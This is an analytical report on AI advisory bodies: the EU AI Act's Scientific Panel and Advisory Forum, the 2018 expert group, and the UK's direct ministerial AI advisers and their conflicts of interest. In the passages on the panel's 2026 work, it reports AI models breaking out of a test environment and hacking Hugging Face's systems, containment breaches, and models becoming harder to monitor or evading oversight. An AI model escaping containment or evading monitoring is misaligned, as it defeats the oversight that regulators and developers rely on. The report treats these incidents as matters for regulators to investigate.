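The Office has to explain why it refused a request for documents but not why it closed an alert, which is odd because closing an alert is the more serious matter. The regulation also does not require it to tell the member states when it closes an alert. The regulation's list of documents to publish does not mention alerts. It does include the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where publication would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests.

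Members must not disclose confidential information they acquire through the panel. If a majority thought the Office had wrongly dismissed a warning, they might be able to say very little about it in public.

There are good reasons to leave the decision with the AI Office. Measures can be very costly for a company, and a company can challenge the Commission in court more easily than it can challenge a group of part-time advisers. The Office may also know about an investigation that the panel is unaware of. But the Office could send the panel confidential written reasons for closing an alert without giving up any authority.

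### Meetings and output, June to December 2026

In July, the month after the panel's appointment, OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's systems, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In August, once the Commission could enforce the rules, it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). There is no public sign that the panel helped write these first requests.

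By early November, the members had nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. The date of the panel's first regular meeting does not seem to be public, but it must have been online, because members first met in person at the second.

The special meeting of 9 October fell between these, and Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen attended it. The panel discussed incidents in which people had lost control of models. It also discussed two technical trends, monitorability (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to build better AI systems).

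On the same day, Virkkunen said the EU's existing rules were adequate for dealing with rogue agents, The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported. Others were less sure. The AI Act generally exempts tests before a model's release, and the Hugging Face break-in began in such a test, according to a New York Times report cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt five days after the special meeting. The panel can advise on how dangerous an unreleased model is but cannot decide whether the Act applies to it. The exemption could also limit what the AI Office can do after an alert about such a model.

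The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, for which the panel suggested questions after the special meeting, covered three subjects, according to the European Commission:

- every case in which a model had breached containment
- whether the incidents had affected the EU
- what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and in their safety and security practices

According to an article in Rapporteur that Uuk summarised, the Commission also asked the companies about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The companies' answers are not public.

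The panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November, in Brussels and online. In the morning, the AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions and on its priorities that needed scientific advice. It also invited members to suggest topics for future work. In the afternoon, the panel discussed the scope of its initial work in five areas:

- evaluations of models
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
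- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control

Apart from evaluations, these areas closely follow the four systemic risks in the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The main addition is "socio-technical risks". The term is broad enough to cover discrimination, but it is still unclear whether the panel will work on discrimination.

The panel was still defining its first projects almost six months into a two-year term. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, includes the members' declarations but no opinion, recommendation, alert or rules of procedure. The secretariat can withhold an opinion to protect confidential information, and it has no clear duty to publish an alert, so the panel may have issued opinions or alerts that outsiders cannot see. The rules of procedure must be published without any such exception, so the panel had probably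 not adopted them yet, although the Commission may have been slow to put them online.

The missing rules are supposed to set deadlines for tasks and establish how members vote. The panel could probably issue an alert without them, since the regulation sets the required majority, but it would have to improvise much of the procedure.

### How much influence the panel has had

The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are the best evidence that the panel has influenced enforcement. The Commission says the panel contributed to them, but it has an interest in making its new advisers look useful, and it has not identified which questions came from the panel.

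The question about monitoring may be one of them, since the special meeting covered monitorability. But AI Office staff may have already had the idea and put the topic on the agenda themselves. The Office would almost certainly have asked about the break-ins without the panel's help, so the panel probably influenced the technical detail of the questions more than the decision to ask them.

It is also unclear whether the panel will see the answers. The Commission describes the requests as the AI Office's own, and the panel's access rights under the regulation apply to information the panel formally requested through a rapporteur. If the panel only made suggestions, the Office can choose whether to share the replies. Without them, the panel will find it hard to suggest good follow-up questions.

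The AI Office has good reason to use the panel because its own safety unit had only 38 people in July 2026. The panel has 60 members, but they have worked far less time than the unit's staff. If all 60 had spent three full days in meetings, the total would be 180 working days, less than two full-time employees would work in six months. If every member worked 50 paid days a year, their time would equal that of about 14 full-time staff, and their fees would total €1.35 million a year.

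A small staff also limits how much help the Office can use. Staff have to write each request, brief the rapporteur, check for conflicts of interest and turn the report into a decision. Some must also help run the panel's secretariat. The panel can save the Office time on a hard technical question, but more advice may not speed up enforcement if nobody has time to act on it.

The Office can also get outside expertise without the panel. In March 2026, before the panel existed, The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had quietly hired external specialists, including the non-profit evaluator METR, to help its regulators spot signs of models evading human oversight. The panel is more useful than a contractor when officials have missed a problem or would prefer not to deal with it, but they are also unlikely to ask for its advice in those cases.

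Members can raise such a problem themselves, but they would not be paid for doing so and might not have access to the company's evidence. An alert about the Hugging Face break-in would have forced the AI Office to make a formal decision, but it would have added little new information because the Office already knew about the break-in. An alert would matter more if a member discovered a danger that the company had not disclosed.

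Outside pressure may give the panel more to do. Axel Voss, a German MEP, has said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. In November, The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others wrote an open letter urging EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of models from the market. They also complained that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results. Several panel members have the skills for such checks, but they can examine a company's model for the EU only if the Commission appoints them.

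## The Advisory Forum and its 174 members

Companies, campaign groups, universities and trade unions advise the Commission and the AI Board through the Advisory Forum. It covers the whole AI Act, while the Scientific Panel deals mainly with general-purpose models. The Forum has 174 members, nearly three times as many as the panel. Its members may work for AI providers, which panel members generally may not do. By December 2026 the Forum had met twice, and no written advice from it was public.

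### What Article 67 provides

Article 67 of the AI Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial members, and between small and large firms, but sets no numbers. It also does not specify which category universities belong to, so the Commission has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as balanced. A recital, reproduced in the European Union's *Article 67 Advisory forum* (2024), adds the "social partners" (trade unions and employers' organisations).

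Five bodies have permanent seats:

- the Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), which advises EU institutions on human rights
- ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency
- CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which write European technical standards

The standards bodies are there because much of the Act depends on their work. A company that follows an official standard for high-risk AI is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares a request for a standard and when it drafts common specifications, the rules it can write itself if suitable standards are missing. So the three bodies advise on the requests they receive and on the rules that could replace their standards. They know well what a standard can achieve, but they also have a reason to argue against common specifications.

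On most other subjects, the Forum depends on being asked for advice. Under the European Commission's text of the article, it may prepare opinions and recommendations "at the request of the Board or the Commission". The article does not mention the Forum giving advice on its own initiative, whereas Scientific Panel members can start work on a warning without being asked. The article also does not require the Commission to follow the Forum's advice or explain why it did not.

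The Forum must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report on its activities. It can invite outsiders and set up permanent or temporary sub-groups. No one has to request the annual report, so members could use it to raise a subject that officials had avoided.

Members serve for two years, and the European Commission treats the term as renewable once, which gives a maximum of four years. The rule is badly drafted, however. Read literally, its wording that the term "may be extended by up to no more than four years" could allow six years in total.

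### Who could apply and on what terms

The Commission opened the call for applications to the Forum on 17 July 2025, a month after the one for the Scientific Panel, and closed both on 14 September. Candidates for the Forum had 59 days to apply, mostly during the summer holidays. CADE's *European Commission opens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025) says the call was open to organisations with a proven record in AI-related fields, while ECTP's *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025) says it was for experts from such organisations.

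In practice, a member is a named person who speaks for an organisation. Karolina Iwanska, for example, sits for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on civil liberties. In its press release, the Commission promised "independent technical expertise" from the Forum. That description is misleading because the Forum's members are supposed to have interests.

Article 67 creates no national seats, but some people also treat the members as national delegates. When Lukáš Benzl, the head of the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, joined the Forum, Brejlová reported in *Česko bude mít hlas v poradním orgánu Unie k AI Actu* that he would represent Czechia.

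Forum members probably have to declare less than panel members do. The Forum is in the Register of Commission Expert Groups, and the Commission's general rules for such groups distinguish between individuals and organisations. For example, the European Commission's 2018 *Call for applications for the selection of members* of an earlier AI group required individuals appointed in a personal capacity to file a declaration of interests. Organisations only had to join the EU's lobbying register and say what kind of body they were. If the Forum works the same way, the public can see that a member comes from a trade association, for example, but not whether she owns shares in an AI company.

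The work is unpaid. Members are expected to attend meetings, join sub-groups and write contributions. Neither CADE nor ECTP mentions travel costs, though the Commission refunded travel and subsistence for the 2018 group.

### The delay and the April letter

The Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026, eight and a half months after the deadline. By then it had been applying parts of the Act for more than a year without the stakeholder body the Act requires.

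Thirty organisations and five individual researchers wrote to Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, on 29 April to complain that they had asked the office several times about the timetable and the selection process and had not received enough information. ECNL (2026) published the letter, whose signatories included Amnesty International, the consumer organisation BEUC and the European Disability Forum.

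They had three main objections to the delay:

- The AI Office and the AI Board were settling questions about banned practices and high-risk systems largely between themselves. Groups without contacts in Brussels found it hard to take part.
- Charities and academics with uncertain funding could not reserve staff time for a body with no start date.
- A forum would have let each kind of stakeholder hear the others' positions, which separate consultations do not.

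The signatories also thought the Forum could have advised on the 2026 amendments to the Act, which postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. According to EDRi's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), the Commission instead discussed those changes at "Reality Checks" with a small group, mostly from industry. This complaint is the most serious, because the amendments were nearly finished when the Forum was appointed in June, so it could do little about them.

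The signatories asked the AI Office to prioritise the Forum, publish a timetable and help civil society take part outside the Forum as well. The Commission is not known to have replied publicly. It named the Forum's members 33 days after the letter, on the same day it announced the Scientific Panel. The timing is weak evidence that the letter worked, since officials must already have assessed most of the applications. The AI Office had to process both sets of applications with a small staff, which may explain the delay but not the lack of information about it.

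### Who the members are

More than 700 applicants competed for the 174 places, so fewer than a quarter succeeded. FRA (2026) describes the 174 as non-permanent members, and the five permanent members bring the total to 179. The European Commission said it had aimed for a balance of gender, geography and expertise, with specialists in AI literacy, general-purpose AI and the industries that the Act covers.

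The Commission's announcement did not break down the members by sector. The only available figure is from ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), which counts 36 members from organisations registered as non-profit, or 21% of the 174. ECNL concludes that groups working for rights and the public interest have only a fifth of the seats.

The 138 members outside ECNL's count may include universities, public bodies and trade unions, most of which would count as non-commercial, so business does not necessarily hold the other four-fifths of the seats. If "balanced" means an equal split, the non-commercial side needs 87 of the 174 seats, and 51 of these would have to come from those 138 members. This is possible, but many of the 51 would be academics, who may have no particular interest in defending consumers or disabled people. A campaigner could therefore reasonably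 feel outnumbered even if the Commission had met the legal test.

### The first two meetings

The Forum first met online on 19 June 2026. In early July it still had no co-chairs or rules of procedure. ECNL sent the Commission proposals for the rules on behalf of a group of human rights organisations and researchers.

The second meeting took place on 16 November, in Brussels and online. Members adopted the rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*:

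- Laura Lázaro Cabrera, for the non-commercial members, is deputy director of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group that had signed the April letter.
- Catarina Nunes Santos, for the commercial members, is chief operating officer and head of compliance at Starkdata, a Portuguese company that sells AI software for predicting business trends. The Commission's notice also gives her surnames in the opposite order.

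Neither co-chair comes from a company that builds the most advanced models. They will serve as co-chairs for two years. The members' terms should end about five months before that period does, unless the Commission renews them.

AI Office staff then reported on enforcement, innovation policy, child protection and cybersecurity. They also presented recent developments in AI, including incidents and the automation of AI research. The chairs of the AI Board and the Scientific Panel explained what each body does.

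Finally, the AI Office presented topics on which it might want advice. Members split into groups to discuss either AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, or AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Both topics suit a mixed body, since a parents' organisation or a consumer group may know more than an engineer about how people use companions, and the companies that deploy agents can describe what goes wrong with them. The notice calls these "possible work streams", so the AI Office had apparently not yet asked for a formal opinion on either.

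Two days later, the Forum's leaders joined the AI Board's discussion of how the three bodies could work together, Uuk reported. National governments therefore heard from the co-chairs before the Forum had any advice to give.

### The 2018 expert group and its red lines

The Commission has relied on a large mixed group for AI advice before. In 2018 it planned a High-Level Expert Group on AI with up to 30 members, but then appointed 52. AlgorithmWatch, which had a seat in the group, says there were 500 applications. The group wrote ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment, and finished its work in July 2020.

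Business held about half the seats. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 of the 52 members from companies and their lobbying associations, and only four experts in ethics. Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, gave the final membership as 50:

| Sector | Members | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 23 | 46% |
| Academia | 17 | 34% |
| Civil society | 6 | 12% |
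| Public bodies | 4 | 8% |

Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, defended this by saying that the group's work went well beyond ethics and that it needed companies of different sizes from different industries. But the Commission had first planned for more civil society members and fewer companies, according to internal documents reported in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). On these figures, non-profits make up a larger share of the Forum than civil society did of the earlier group, though the two counts may use different definitions.

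The best-known dispute was over "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, proposed a list after several workshops. Metzinger told EUobserver that the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then instructed him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry members threatened to leave if the word stayed. The published guidelines used the phrase "critical concerns" instead.

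Metzinger was not a neutral witness, because he had lost the argument, but he was already complaining before the guidelines came out in April 2019. In slides for a European Parliament event that March, Metzinger (2019) wrote, "There are no non-negotiable Red Lines any more". Ursula Pachl of BEUC, another member, also said that industry had got the term removed. She named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby DIGITALEUROPE, who declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), Bonefeld-Dahl praised the group as very diverse and the result as a breakthrough.

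Academics, as well as companies, threatened to leave. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people. Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi said they would withdraw if it stayed, according to Klöver and Fanta, and the group reduced it to a footnote. Because the group was supposed to adopt its texts by consensus, a threat to leave was far more powerful than a single vote.

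In an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of, but still the best in the world on the subject.

The group's conflict-of-interest rules were of little use to outsiders, since the Commission refused to release the members' declarations because they contained personal data. EUobserver found that at least nine of the group's academics and civil society members belonged to institutions funded by large technology companies. Floridi's laboratory at Oxford, for example, had money from Google and Microsoft, though he said this did not influence his advice. The Commission now publishes the Scientific Panel's declarations, but it cannot do the same for the Forum if Forum members do not file any.

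### What reached the AI Act

On its page about the expert group, the European Commission calls the group's work "central" to the EU's approach to AI. The guidelines set out seven requirements for trustworthy AI, including safety, transparency and non-discrimination. EUobserver reported that the Commission used five of them in the AI Act it proposed in April 2021. The Commission left out environmental and social well-being as too vague for a law.

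The deleted red lines did better than Metzinger might have expected in 2019. Klöver and Fanta list four of his examples, and the final Act deals with three of them in some way:

| Proposed red line | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Banned, as "social scoring" |
| Automated identification by facial recognition | Live use by police in public places banned, with exceptions |
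| AI systems that operate in disguise | Allowed, but chatbots and deepfakes need disclosure |
| Research on autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which exempts military AI |

The group probably deserves little credit for these rules, because its members had removed the red lines from their own guidelines, and the Commission, the Parliament and national governments negotiated the bans over the following years. Metzinger and his allies may have had more effect by complaining in public than by arguing inside the group.

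Some members felt ignored. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on AI regulation without consulting the group or waiting for its final results. Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another member, wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that they had learned of the white paper's publication from the press. They concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". This seems too harsh, given how many of the seven requirements the Commission later used. But those requirements were broad enough for almost anyone to accept, and the Commission could decide what they meant in law.

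### Whether so large a body can influence decisions

The Forum is more than three times the size of the 2018 group but starts from a weaker position. The earlier group drafted its own texts before there was any law, while the Forum comments on an existing law, mostly on request. The Forum is too large to do detailed work in full session, since hearing all 179 members for two minutes each would take about six hours.

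Sub-groups will therefore have to do most of the work, with a few people writing each draft, as on the Scientific Panel. A small organisation may gain more from a place in the right sub-group than from its vote in the full Forum. Large companies can more easily supply someone for every sub-group that interests them.

The voting rules also matter, but the Commission's notice on the November meeting does not describe them. If the Forum decides by simple majority, the 36 non-profit members can lose every vote. If it needs consensus, a determined minority can remove whatever it dislikes, as happened to the red lines. The 2018 rules partly addressed this by letting members who voted against a text or abstained attach their reasons to it. That right would be especially useful in the Forum, because officials could learn more from a clear account of who disagrees and why than from a single agreed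 opinion, which may be too bland to help.

The Forum has one advantage over the 2018 group in how it chooses its leaders. The Commission appointed Ala-Pietilä to chair the 2018 group, although on the group's recommendation, whereas the Forum elects its own two co-chairs, one from each side. A co-chair from industry would find it harder to order the removal of a campaigner's proposal if the other co-chair objected.

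None of this helps if officials seek advice elsewhere. In November 2026 the Commission published a draft template for assessing how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights, the kind of document the Forum could advise on. The AI Office wrote it with help from FRA, according to Uuk, and opened it to comments from anyone until 15 January 2027. FRA has a permanent seat on the Forum, but the AI Office could get its help without going through the Forum.

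## Outside advisers to UK ministers and the AI Security Institute

Unlike the Commission under Article 67, UK ministers have no legal duty to keep a standing advisory body on AI. They decide whom to ask, for how long and on what terms, and they have often changed these arrangements. Since 2019 they have set up and closed a council, given the AI Security Institute a chair and an advisory board, and appointed a series of individual advisers, several of whom had invested in AI companies.

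### How ministers appoint advisers

The stricter route is a regulated public appointment. Under the Cabinet Office's *Governance Code on Public Appointments* (2025), the department advertises the role, and the minister agrees the job description, the pay and the make-up of an assessment panel. The panel must include an official and someone independent of the department. It gives the minister the names of all candidates it considers suitable, normally without ranking them.

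The minister then chooses, and can appoint someone the panel rejected. To do that, the minister must consult the Commissioner for Public Appointments (an independent regulator), justify the decision publicly and write to the relevant parliamentary committee. In exceptional cases ministers can skip the competition, but they must publish their reasons.

The best-known AI advisers were appointed through an easier route, the direct ministerial appointment. According to the Cabinet Office's *Guidance on Making Direct Ministerial Appointments* (2026), this route suits short advisory roles for which a minister may have only one person in mind. The minister must consult Downing Street but need not hold a competition. Departments are not supposed to use the route merely to save time or avoid a more open process.

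| | Regulated public appointment | Direct ministerial appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The minister, advised by a panel | The minister |
| Advertised | Yes, with rare exceptions | Usually not |
| Length | Generally no more than two terms or ten years | Usually under 18 months, with an extension of up to 18 more |
| Pay | Agreed by the minister in advance | Normally expenses only |
| Interests | Declared in the application and discussed at interview | Declared to the department before appointment |
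| Publication | Political activity in the past five years | Hours, length and any pay; the department decides which interests to publish |
| Outside regulator | Commissioner for Public Appointments | None |

An outside interest does not automatically rule anyone out under either route. For direct appointments, the test seems to have become looser. An earlier version of the guidance, UK Parliament's *Updated Desk Note on Direct Ministerial Appointments*, barred an appointment unless a senior official was satisfied that the candidate had no actual conflict of interest. Under the 2026 guidance, the permanent secretary (the department's most senior official) reports any risks, and the minister should be "comfortable" that conflicts can be managed. The decision has therefore moved from a civil servant to the minister who wants the appointment. The standard appointment letter still requires advisers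 to avoid conflicts and to stay out of any matter in which they have a financial interest.

The *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees and Councils* (2021), updated in March 2024, covers how departments should set up and run committees that help them interpret scientific evidence. Some advisory committee posts are regulated public appointments and others are not, so the way members are appointed varies. Under the rules on interests at the Council for Science and Technology (CST), for example, each member keeps a register entry up to date, warns the chairs of any conflict in advance and withdraws from the discussion.

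The Cabinet Office accepts that many outsiders sit on working groups and task forces without a formal appointment, because the government expects little of their time. Each department decides when a role has become important enough to need formal terms. This gives officials useful freedom, but an informal adviser whom a minister listens to can have more influence than a formally appointed one.

### The AI Council and the Taskforce's advisory board

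The AI Council, a committee of outside experts formed in 2019 and chaired by the entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, advised ministers on matters such as skills, data and business use of AI. Its *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 made 16 recommendations, including a national AI strategy, and the government published one that September. By 2023 ministers were paying more attention to the risks of the most capable models, and the council closed that year.

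Its successor in influence was the Foundation Model Taskforce, a government team that later became the AI Safety Institute. In September 2023 the Taskforce announced an external advisory board. The members included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI on making language models behave as people intend. But a good part of the board came from inside the government, including the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and other national security officials.

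The board continued after the Taskforce ended. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* dates Clifford's membership of the Institute's board from 3 November 2023, the day after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Clifford also chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research. According to ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2025), he was still vice-chair of the Institute's board in July 2025. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's website described the board's members as leaders in national security and machine learning but named only Bengio.

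It is unclear which rules apply to the board's members. In December 2025, the minister Ian Murray listed the department's direct appointments, with their hours and dates, in a written answer to Parliament (*Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2025). The list does not include seats on the Institute's board, so the members may serve informally. If so, the department does not have to publish their hours, and outsiders have no register of their interests to check.

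The Institute has also set aside more than £15 million for research grants. Its Alignment Project, a fund launched in July 2025 for research into making AI systems behave as intended, has a separate expert advisory board, which also includes Bengio. Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people best able to judge the applications probably know many of the applicants.

### Ian Hogarth's investments

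Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Taskforce in June 2023 and stayed on when it became the Institute. Two months before his appointment, he had argued in the *Financial Times* that companies, including some he had invested in, were racing dangerously towards "God-like AI".

DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four holdings that fell directly within the Taskforce's work:

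- Anthropic, which develops the Claude models
- Stability AI, known for its image generator
- Conjecture, an AI safety start-up
- Lakera, which sells security tools for AI systems

Hogarth agreed with the permanent secretary to give up these investments. By February 2025 he had sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and had arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares. He also sold his stake in Faculty, a British AI company, although the department did not consider it within the Taskforce's scope.

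The most unusual safeguard was that DSIT fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023, so that Hogarth could not profit from anything that happened after he took the job. Anthropic's value had risen many times over by February 2025, so the rule may have cost him a lot of money. DSIT did not name the buyers.

Hogarth also promised not to share inside information with his outside interests and to stay out of purchasing decisions about companies in which he had a financial interest. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, but had to withdraw from its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the Institute's scope. He could benefit from those companies only as a minority, passive investor in a fund.

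These terms were stricter on shares than those of the EU's Scientific Panel, whose members need only declare their larger holdings. They were weaker on Hogarth's role at Plural. He could stay out of his partners' discussions of AI companies, but he could not forget what he had learned at the Institute about where the technology was heading. Any working investor would have the same problem, and only barring working investors from the post would remove it.

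DSIT first published Hogarth's register of interests on 18 October 2024, 16 months after his appointment. The department began publishing registers for individual direct appointees only that month (DSIT, 2024). *Direct appointments* (2022), which set the rules in force when he was appointed, required appointees to follow the code of conduct for board members of public bodies, and that code required him to declare his interests to DSIT. For most of his first term, officials therefore knew what he owned and had agreed what to do about it, but the public could not judge whether the arrangement was good enough.

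By his last term, which ran from 10 February to 9 December 2025, Hogarth's time commitment was only ten days a year, according to Murray. At that rate, a chair can advise the director, make introductions and defend the organisation to ministers, but cannot supervise its research.

It is unclear whether Hogarth left. Murray listed the appointment as ended, but the Institute's website still named Hogarth as chair in June 2026. He may have stayed on under a new arrangement, or the Institute may not have updated the page. June 2026 was also three years after his first appointment, and three years is the normal maximum under the current guidance.

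### Matt Clifford's unpublished interests

Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies and invests in them. Besides sitting on the Institute's board, he held three other government roles on AI. He represented the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in preparing the 2023 summit, led the review behind the AI Opportunities Action Plan in summer 2024, and became Keir Starmer's AI Opportunities Adviser on 13 January 2025.

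The last of these was a direct appointment for one day a week. In *Matt Clifford*, an answer to Parliament, the minister Feryal Clark (2025) said the role was unpaid and that Clifford reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary. Clifford was to advise on carrying out the plan he had written and suggest ways to help British AI firms and attract talent, according to Government Technology's *Matt Clifford appointed AI Opportunities Adviser*.

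He had many more business ties than Hogarth. In *Revealed*, the investigative newsletter Democracy for Sale counted his financial interests in almost 500 technology companies. Many of these probably came through Entrepreneur First, which makes small investments in many start-ups. Such a large total makes any single holding seem more dangerous than it is, but it also makes Hogarth's remedy impractical. An adviser can sell four stakes, but one with hundreds would have to withdraw from most discussions about helping British AI firms.

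The argument that followed was mainly about public disclosure. In a second article, *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt*, Democracy for Sale reported that Clifford's official register left out a role at an AI investment fund connected with Hakluyt, a corporate advisory firm. DSIT replied that Clifford had declared all relevant interests to the department "in full" and was selling financial interests that fell within the scope of his duties. It did not explain the omission. Ian Blackford, a member of the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics, called the decision not to publish everything a failure.

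Both sides could be right. Clifford may have told officials everything, as DSIT said, and officials may have published only part of it, which the current guidance expressly allows. ARIA's public register similarly leaves out personal shareholdings that its board members have disclosed privately. But Clark had answered Parliament's question about conflicts by pointing out that Clifford's interests and the safeguards were on the government's website, which is reassuring only if the published list is complete.

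Timing is also a concern, because an interest in a supplier is easier to deal with before the adviser writes the plan than five months afterwards. DSIT first published Clifford's register in October 2024 and updated it on 24 February 2025 to record that he had sold his shares in Faculty, which sells AI services to the government. He therefore probably still owned them while he was leading the review. No published evidence connects the shares to anything he recommended.

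Clifford did not serve his full year. In June 2025 Downing Street confirmed that he would leave at the end of July for family reasons, as Health Tech World's *UK AI adviser to step down after six months* (2025) reported. Murray still listed him as a serving adviser that December and gave his start date as January 2024, a year too early. The list was probably out of date, which is a poor sign because answers like Murray's are one of the few ways Parliament can find out who advises ministers.

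### Who advises ministers in late 2026

In July 2026 Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, abolished DSIT and merged some of its responsibilities into a new business department, according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. Others went elsewhere. The Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet took responsibility for the AI Security Institute and a new AI Taskforce. The taskforce directs the government's AI strategy and is unrelated to the 2023 body of nearly the same name.

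Patrick Vallance chairs the new Taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). He is not really an outsider, since he was the government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and then a science minister. He also chairs a development project for the area between Oxford and Cambridge. The Cabinet Office did not mention pay or hours for either role.

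Jade Leung was both the prime minister's AI adviser and the Institute's chief technology officer, full-time roles that she gave up at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would become the Institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the Taskforce, while taking a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The announcement again gave no details of pay, hours or length of service. If the vice-chair and adviser roles are direct appointments, the government should have published those details under its own June guidance, generally at the time of appointment.

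Her old post was still empty in late October. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026), citing the Guardian, reported that Burnham wanted an adviser on advanced AI, its use in public services and its effects on jobs, especially for new graduates. The vacancy is awkward because, as BCS's *All change in government departments for the tech sector* noted, the government had promised that a prime ministerial adviser would support the Taskforce.

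Henry de Zoete has moved easily between kinds of role. He advised Sunak on AI from 2023 to 2024 and returned in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reported that he described himself as an investor in more than 100 start-ups. His advisory work included attracting investment and helping British technology firms to grow. *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (UKTN, 2026) reported that he became director of the Institute in August. He signed a letter to Burnham in that role at the end of November (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

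In March, however, de Zoete joined as a civil servant, so the rules for direct appointments did not apply. DSIT would not tell Trendall's publication de Zoete's hours or pay, or whether it had advertised the job or considered anyone else. It said only that it had followed the civil service's recruitment rules, which normally require open competition but allow exceptions for temporary jobs and rare skills. The public therefore learned less about de Zoete's part-time job than about Clifford's, even though civil service recruitment is supposed to be more demanding than direct appointment.

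Several smaller roles were created in late 2025. Murray's list has three "AI Ambassadors", each serving two days a year until 21 November 2026:

- Simon Johnson, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology
- Tom Blomfield, a founder of the online bank Monzo
- Raia Hadsell, a research executive at Google DeepMind

Hadsell could not sit on the EU's Scientific Panel while working for a model provider. But an ambassador's job is mostly to promote a policy, and two days a year leaves little time for independent analysis.

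James Wise, a venture capitalist, had ten days a year as Sovereign AI Champion over the same period. Bengio had 26 days a year as chair of the International AI Safety Report until March 2026.

Pay seems to depend on the subject as much as on the work. Kate Dearden (2025), in *Department for Business and Trade*, another answer to Parliament, listed Chris Dungey as the unpaid champion for AI in advanced manufacturing, with no fixed hours. The co-chair of the government's Steel Council, also a direct appointee, received £850 a day for 47 days a year, or nearly £40,000, so ministers can evidently pay outside advisers when they want to. Many AI advisers probably do not need the money because they have other income, which is also why so many of them have investments to declare.

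### What came of the AI Opportunities Action Plan

The AI Opportunities Action Plan is the clearest case of one part-time adviser shaping British AI policy. Clifford was its lead reviewer from 22 July to 3 September 2024, for four to eight days a month. If he kept to that schedule, he spent six to eleven days on it, so officials must have done much of the research and drafting.

The government published the plan on 13 January 2025, more than four months after the review ended. It contained 50 recommendations on computing power, data, skills, the use of AI in public services and support for British companies. The government announced the same day that it would take all 50 forward, agreeing with nearly all in full and the rest in part. Clifford's appointment as adviser also began that day.

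The high rate of acceptance is somewhat misleading. An outside expert who hands over a finished report can expect ministers to reject some of it, but here officials had four months to discuss the text before anyone else saw it. In that time they could settle the costs and remove anything the Treasury would not accept. The version Clifford handed over in September does not seem to be public, so outsiders cannot compare it with the published one, as they can compare the successive drafts of the EU's codes of practice.

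Some of the results are easy to identify:

| What the plan recommended | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| "AI Growth Zones", with faster planning approval and better access to power for data centres | The government named the first at Culham in Oxfordshire and later added others across the UK |
| A state unit to support British AI companies | The government set up a Sovereign AI unit and appointed Wise as its champion |
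| AI champions for important industries | Appointments include Dungey for advanced manufacturing |
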